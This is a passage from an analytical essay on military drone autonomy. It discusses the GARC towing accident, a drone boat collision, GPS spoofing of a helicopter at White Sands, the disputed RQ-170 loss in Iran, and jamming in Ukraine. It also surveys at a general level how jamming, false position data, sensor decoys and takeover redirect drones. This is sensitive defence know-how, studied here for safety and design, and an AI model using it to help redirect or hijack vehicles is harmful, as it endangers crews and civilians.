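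The autonomy mode came on anyway. It had a rule to keep the drone 80 metres away from every other object, and the drone sped off with the tow rope still attached. If the rope was shorter than 80 metres, the drone couldn't get that far from the towboat without breaking free. It accelerated, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The drone then turned back towards the captain, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. Another captain put his boat in the way, and a third boat picked the man up. The episode lasted about three minutes.

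Nobody on the towboat could take control of the drone. There was also very little time. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) gives a GARC's speed as 22 knots, at which a boat covers 80 metres in about seven seconds.

According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock meant to stop the drone boat from switching into autonomy mode. The Isegoria passage doesn't explain how disabling the lock led the boat to switch modes. L3Harris said that the operator wasn't one of its employees and defended its software.

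In August 2025, a Reuters report by David Jeans cited a person with direct knowledge who attributed this accident and a later collision to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Such a problem is plausible because the U.S. Navy, according to its description of the GARC programme, was testing autonomy software from both government and industry on these boats.

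The accounts are compatible. An operator may have sent the wrong message, and the software may have accepted it when it should have asked for confirmation or detected that the boat was under tow. However, only the inadvertent command has official support. The detailed description of the operator's mistake comes from a book, and the claims of software failures come from an unnamed source.

If Manson is right, this behaviour was unplanned, even though it came from a function the designers built deliberately. The 80-metre rule made sense in open water, but nobody had delegated the driving to the boat while it was in the harbour. An engineer could reasonably call the swerving a planned function with an unwanted result, because the rule may have worked as written. That description fits the turn back towards the captain less well, since a boat keeping its distance should have moved away.

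A rating of the boat's autonomy level at sea would have indicated that it could drive itself, but not that it might start doing so in the harbour. A rating for the tow would have been more misleading, because the correct level with the autonomy off and the engine in neutral was zero, which would have implied that the captain was pulling an inert object. He needed to know who could switch the autonomy on, where they could do it from, and how to switch it off himself. Caton's fail-safe modes for every segment of a mission would have had to cover the tow.

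Engineers later added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands, and a prominent display of the current mode. The display gives operators information that the Patriot tactical director lacked when he made his launchers ready. It also modestly supports the case for using levels, provided that people can see the current level and have time to act on it. The button is probably more valuable because it can prevent an accidental change of mode.

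### The collision in July

A few weeks after the capsizing, two drone boats collided in another Navy test off California. A boat built by Saronic, a rival of BlackSea, had stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit the Saronic boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Jeans obtained videos of the crash. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) noted that the moving boat hit a wave and rose out of the water just before impact, then appeared to continue on its course.

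The public evidence is too thin to classify this accident. The first boat may have stopped because of a fault, or because it was programmed to stop when it detected one. The second boat could operate autonomously or by remote control, and the reports don't say which mode it was in. If a person was steering, the collision may have been an ordinary human mistake. If software was steering, investigators would need to know whether the software was supposed to avoid obstacles and whether the boat's sensors had detected the stationary boat.

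The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment on the accidents, and the Pentagon didn't answer Jeans's questions about their cause. Two people told him that the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million after the collision. The pause suggests that officials were worried about the company's software or its role in the tests, but it doesn't show that the software caused either accident.

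In this collision, an autonomy level would have been useful mainly as a clue to who was driving. The test team couldn't have used it to predict that the first boat would stop or that the second wouldn't avoid it. The team needed a rule for what the other boats should do when one of them broke down.

Stopping is a common fail-safe, but it can be dangerous in traffic. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post that relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a test in May 2025 in which drone boats using software from the defence company Anduril rejected commands and automatically went idle. Navy personnel spent the night towing them back, and the drifting boats became a potential hazard to others in the exercise. If the designers had programmed the boats to idle after a fault, the fail-safe worked as planned but was a poor response for a crowded stretch of water.

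A Pentagon spokesperson told Jeans that the trials were part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Finding faults is one purpose of testing, so this is a reasonable defence of the boats' failures, but it does not justify towing one of them without giving the captain a way to stop it.

The possible harm has since grown. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Navy drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the hull of a retired warship during an exercise. The strike worked as intended, but if an armed boat lurched forward while under tow, it could kill the captain and people nearby. The Navy therefore needs to check the safety lock and the new button as carefully as it checks the software that steers the boat to its target.

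## Jamming, spoofing and loss of the control link

The Fire Scout that failed to turn back was flying over Maryland, where nobody had a reason to interfere with it. In a war, an enemy usually does, and can cut a drone's links, feed it false positions, deceive its sensors or take control of it. Each of these differently affects which tasks the drone performs and for whom.

### What each kind of disruption does to the machine

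Cutting the control link stops information from reaching the machine but does not feed it false information, so its lost-link program, if it has one, takes over. Many drones also depend on satellite navigation, which a jammer can block separately. A patrol drone that loses only its control link can still fly home by satellite navigation. If it loses only satellite navigation, a pilot who recognises the ground on the video can still direct it. If it loses both, it cannot follow its program for flying home unless it has another way to work out its position.

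A drone that receives false position data keeps correcting its course, but from the wrong starting point, so an attacker who controls the error can choose where the drone goes. The operator's map may show the same false position. In that case, an operator who is on the loop for navigation and has a perfect link still has no reason to step in.

Deceiving a sensor affects what the drone recognises, so an enemy who puts out a decoy may determine what the drone attacks without being able to steer it.

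An enemy takes over a drone by replacing the operator's commands or the designers' software with its own. If an enemy pilot then steers the drone by hand, its autonomy has arguably fallen, because it is now at level 1 on Sheridan's scale, where a human does everything. Level 1 applies whichever side the human is on.

| Disruption | What the machine usually does | Does it act for someone else? |
|---|---|---|
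| Link cut | Stops, crashes or follows its lost-link program | Only if the enemy exploits a predictable response |
| False position data | Keeps navigating, to the wrong place | Yes, if the attacker controls the error |
| Sensor deceived | Performs its task on the wrong object, or misses the right one | In part, because the enemy influences the target |
| Control taken over | Obeys the enemy's commands or software | Yes |

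Accidents can cause some of these effects, but a series of false positions that leads a drone to an enemy airfield is unlikely to be an accident.

Some attacks happen before take-off. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's *SoK*, a 2026 survey of 1,899 studies of unmanned-vehicle security, sorts attacks by communication channel and by stage in the vehicle's life. It notes that maintenance connections also carry routes and flight boundaries. If an enemy used one to change the patrol drone's route, the drone would follow the altered plan exactly, and an investigator who compared the flight with that plan would find nothing wrong. The unit therefore needs to keep its record of what it delegated somewhere other than on the drone.

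Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh also warn that an attack on one link can push a system into an unexpected state or expose its other connections. A single incident may therefore belong in more than one row of the table.

### The 2012 demonstration at White Sands

In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin showed that false satellite signals could mislead a civilian drone. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to try it at White Sands in New Mexico, according to the university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). The university called it the first known unequivocal demonstration that taking over a drone this way was technically feasible.

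The drone, a small helicopter called the Hornet Mini, was hovering at about 60 feet, using GPS to hold its position. According to a press account quoted by the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, the researchers were on a hilltop a kilometre away. Their signal made the helicopter calculate that it was rising straight up. Another account on the laboratory's site describes the aircraft dropping "like a stone" while its operator had no idea it had been hijacked.

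The autopilot was apparently correcting for a climb that had never happened. Its task was to hold a height, and it did so correctly given the information it had, so the drop was an unwanted result of a planned function. It would have looked like a malfunction to someone on the ground.

The test is weaker evidence about military drones. *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Rees, 2012) describes the target as an unprotected aircraft in ideal conditions. The helicopter could fly without GPS, but the team switched off that mode because they wanted an aircraft that relied on GPS. Civil GPS signals are also unencrypted and unauthenticated (WNCG, *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, 2012), whereas military receivers can use protected signals.

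Todd Humphreys, who led the research, testified to Congress a month later that building a spoofing device from scratch was beyond the average person, though new tools were making it easier (Humphreys, 2012, *Taking It to the House*). He said no defence was foolproof, but affordable ones could make an attack much harder. He wanted the government to require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones heavier than 18 pounds.

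Vulnerability to false positions doesn't rise steadily with the level of autonomy. The helicopter at White Sands was vulnerable because it held its position by itself and had only one source of information about where it was. A pilot steering by eye would probably have noticed that it was sinking, and a more capable machine could have checked the satellite signal against its other sensors.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

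Seven months earlier, the United States had lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone, in Iran. Few of the facts are settled. American officials said that they lost contact with the aircraft on 29 November 2011 (Government Executive, *Officials*, 2011) and that it had been on a secret mission for the CIA (Raddatz and Martinez, *Is U.S. Drone Shown on Iran TV Real?*, 2011). Iranian television showed a drone on 8 December. American officials at first doubted that it was the missing aircraft, but President Obama later asked Iran to return the RQ-170.

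The cause is disputed, and Iran's account changed. Some early reports from Iran said its forces had shot the drone down, but an Iranian military official then said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). An unnamed Iranian engineer gave the most detailed version in The Christian Science Monitor's *Exclusive: Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He claimed that Iranian specialists cut the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran as if returning to its base in Afghanistan.

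American officials blamed a malfunction. A Pentagon spokesman told reporters there was no indication of "hostile activity of any kind", and other officials thought the navigation system had probably failed. Government Executive observed that officials had no evidence of hacking, but that it was unclear how they would know. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, later said the service knew the cause and that Iran was not involved, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*. He mentioned an investigation into whether pilot error and technical faults had combined, but didn't release its findings.

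Outside experts were mostly sceptical of the Iranian claim. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* reported that Iran would have faced major technical hurdles, though none was impossible to overcome. American engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which track its movements from on board, so false satellite signals might not have been enough. But the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, cited an unnamed official who said that US reports on the incident pointed to spoofing.

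A malfunction seems more likely, because a named official with access to the investigation ruled out Iranian involvement. But he had an obvious reason to deny an embarrassing loss and published no evidence. The White Sands test doesn't settle the matter either, because it involved a civilian helicopter with its protection switched off.

The classification depends on which account is true. If the navigation system failed, the drone did something nobody had planned. If Iran deceived the navigation system, the drone's automatic return worked as built, but to Iran's benefit. The drone's level of autonomy is the same in both accounts, and the pictures on Iranian television are consistent with either.

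In both accounts, as with the Fire Scout, the drone may have kept flying under control after another function had failed. Iran said it came down near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside the country, and American officials said it had glided across the border from Afghanistan. If it glided without power from 50,000 feet, it must have travelled about 15 miles forward for every mile it fell. An aircraft tumbling out of control couldn't do that, so something on board was probably still keeping it level.

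The RQ-170's planned response to a lost link also included corrupting some of its own software. This was supposed to happen if the drone's communications system didn't receive the right signals at certain points. Government Executive reported that officials didn't know which programs had survived. Operators can't use the lost link to find out whether any such program worked.

### How jamming changes the work of drones in Ukraine

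Both sides in Ukraine have good reason to jam drones. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025), a Modern War Institute article, cites reports that drones account for two thirds of Russia's daily losses. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* reports Ukrainian officers' claim that their Lima jamming system neutralises between 70 and 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones in its area, but nobody has independently verified the figure.

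One answer to jamming is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds as it flies, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot can do the same job as before, so the division of work between pilot and drone has not changed.

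The other response to jamming is to automate some of the pilot's work. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reports that jamming is driving the use of AI in drones in Ukraine, where pilots still fly them by hand but software recognises objects and steers the last stretch to the target. An analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026) that drones with some autonomy can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut them off from the operator. Ukrainian developers are also adding navigation that works without satellites.

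How much the software has to do after the link fails depends partly on how far from the target the jamming begins. Suppose a drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour towards a truck. If the link fails 500 metres away, the pilot has probably already chosen the truck as the target, and the software only has to steer for 18 seconds. If the link fails five kilometres away, the drone still has three minutes to fly, and the pilot may not have seen the truck. If not, the unit has to give up the attack or let the software choose a target. Letting the software choose would make the weapon autonomous instead of semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. A stronger jammer, by cutting the link farther from the target, can therefore lead a force to use autonomous weapons.

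In the more autonomous arrangement, an operator guides the drone to the target's area, and if contact fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it by itself, according to an expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The expert warns that an error while the drone flies 200 kilometres on its own could make it a threat to civilians or its own side. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

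These reports are reasonable evidence of what forces are trying to build and why, but much weaker evidence of how well the software works, because they rely largely on people who use or promote it. Reliable figures on how often the software picks the wrong target would be more useful than more accounts of successful strikes.

Adding such software in the field also creates a legal problem. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains that when American soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, its original legal opinion no longer applies and they need a new one. According to the article, a centralised review is unlikely to keep up with the kind of changes soldiers are making in Ukraine. That seems right if a drone unit needs new software every time the enemy moves its jammers.

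Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state would be accountable if a weapon selected and attacked targets without human input. Jamming doesn't remove the commander's responsibility. A commander who knows what the software will do if the link fails, and sends the drone into an area where failure is likely, has in effect approved that behaviour before launch.

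### Permissions that change with conditions

Designers can decide in advance what a machine may do when its links fail. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* treats this as a form of human judgment. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system, for example, choose beforehand among programs with different amounts of autonomy for different threats, instead of approving every interception.

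Corbett applies a similar idea to reconnaissance drones. Officers already tell their troops the purpose of a mission and its key tasks, so that the troops can continue if they lose contact. In his fictional example, jamming cuts several drones off from their operators. The drones switch to tasks that the unit stored before launch. They visit a list of areas, navigating without satellites, and look for particular enemy equipment. When a drone finds something, it flies back towards where it lost contact until it can report the location.

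In this proposal, the drone takes on more tasks when it loses the link, but firing isn't one of them. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but some risk remains. The drone estimates the target's location from its own estimated position, and if both estimates are wrong, the artillery may hit the wrong place. Corbett wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology existed but no single military drone combined all of it.

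In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli uses the term "permission state" for the actions that a weapon's software may take without new human input. He argues that when data or links degrade, the weapon should immediately lose every permission that depended on them and keep the rest.

The patrol drone might have these permissions, which are invented for illustration.

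| Condition | Navigating | Filming and tracking | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link and position reliable | Yes | Yes | If the operator approves |
| Link lost, position reliable | Yes, on a stored route | Yes | No |
| Link working, position doubtful | With the operator steering | Yes | Only after a fresh check of the target |
| Link lost, position doubtful | Towards home, by onboard sensors | Yes | No |

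This comes close to what the critics of autonomy levels asked for, because each function has its own entry and the entries change during the mission. Cutting the link takes away the drone's permission to fire, which also avoids the strange result in ALFUS, where the same event raises the drone's score.

Systems must also restore permissions they have withdrawn, and Oktenli thinks designers have neglected this step. Suppose a weapon loses its permission to attack because its position data is unreliable, and then receives one clean position update. If its software restores the permission at once, an enemy who can switch the interference on and off can influence when the weapon may fire. The permission may also switch on and off repeatedly as the signal hovers around a threshold.

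Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Designers would first define what evidence each action requires. A failure would remove permissions at once, but restoring them would require evidence that lasts, and perhaps confirmation from another sensor or the operator. A restored permission would apply only to the evidence that justified it, so a new target track would need a new permission. Testers would then attack the recovery process and record how the permissions changed over time. He says that keeping such a record is not yet an explicit standard in Pentagon testing.

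One objection is that an enemy could protect itself by jamming constantly. Oktenli replies that the weapon could still navigate, watch and relay data, and that keeping full permissions under jamming "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good reason not to let the weapon fire, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a force that a drone can watch but not attack has still gained a good deal of protection.

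Slow recovery could mean that less disruption is needed to gain that protection. If a weapon needs 60 seconds of good data before it may fire again, and something disturbs the data for five seconds in every minute, the good periods last only 55 seconds. The weapon never regains permission to fire, even though its data is good 92 per cent of the time. With instant recovery it could fire during all of that time, including at moments the enemy had chosen. Failing to fire is clearly the better failure near civilians, but it may not be for a ship under missile attack, and Oktenli accepts that different missions need different recovery rules.

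### The 2020 study of counter autonomy

The Defense Science Board listed outside threats in a chapter of its 2012 report. In June 2018 the Pentagon's head of research ordered a separate study of the subject, according to Inside Defense, and this became the board's *Counter Autonomy* (2020). Robin Murphy and James Shields, who led the 2012 task force, were also members of the new one, so the two studies are not independent. Only an executive summary of the 2020 study is readily available, and it omits the recommendation on intelligence as sensitive.

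The Board later broadened its 2016 definition of autonomous systems to cover those that can act "in accordance with delegated and bounded authority". Under this definition, a drone that always flies the same stored route home would arguably count as autonomous again. The Board also acknowledged that a system may have some autonomous functions without being autonomous overall, and concluded that "wherever autonomy is introduced, there is potential to attack it".

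New functions can also remove old weaknesses. A Ukrainian drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres needs no radio link over that distance, so jamming achieves less. The drone depends instead on recognising the target, which gives the enemy a reason to use decoys. A buyer should therefore ask what information each function relies on and how easily an enemy could block or falsify it.

The Board found many American programmes for stopping drones but very little work on countering other autonomous systems. It recommended appointing a senior official for counter autonomy, separate from the officials promoting autonomy but with equal authority. It also recommended having teams attack American systems in exercises and testing the systems' resilience throughout their service lives. Separating the two jobs is sensible, because an official whose success depends on fielding a system has less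 reason to look for ways to defeat it.

The Board defines counter autonomy as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission, including shooting it down or corrupting its data. The definition is too broad to explain why a particular drone failed, but it covers making operators lose trust in the machine, a method the other schemes overlook. An enemy could set out so many decoys that the patrol drone's truck-spotting software raises false alarms all day, until the operator switches it off and searches the video by eye. The enemy would then have taken an autonomous function away from the drone without jamming a signal or altering any software.
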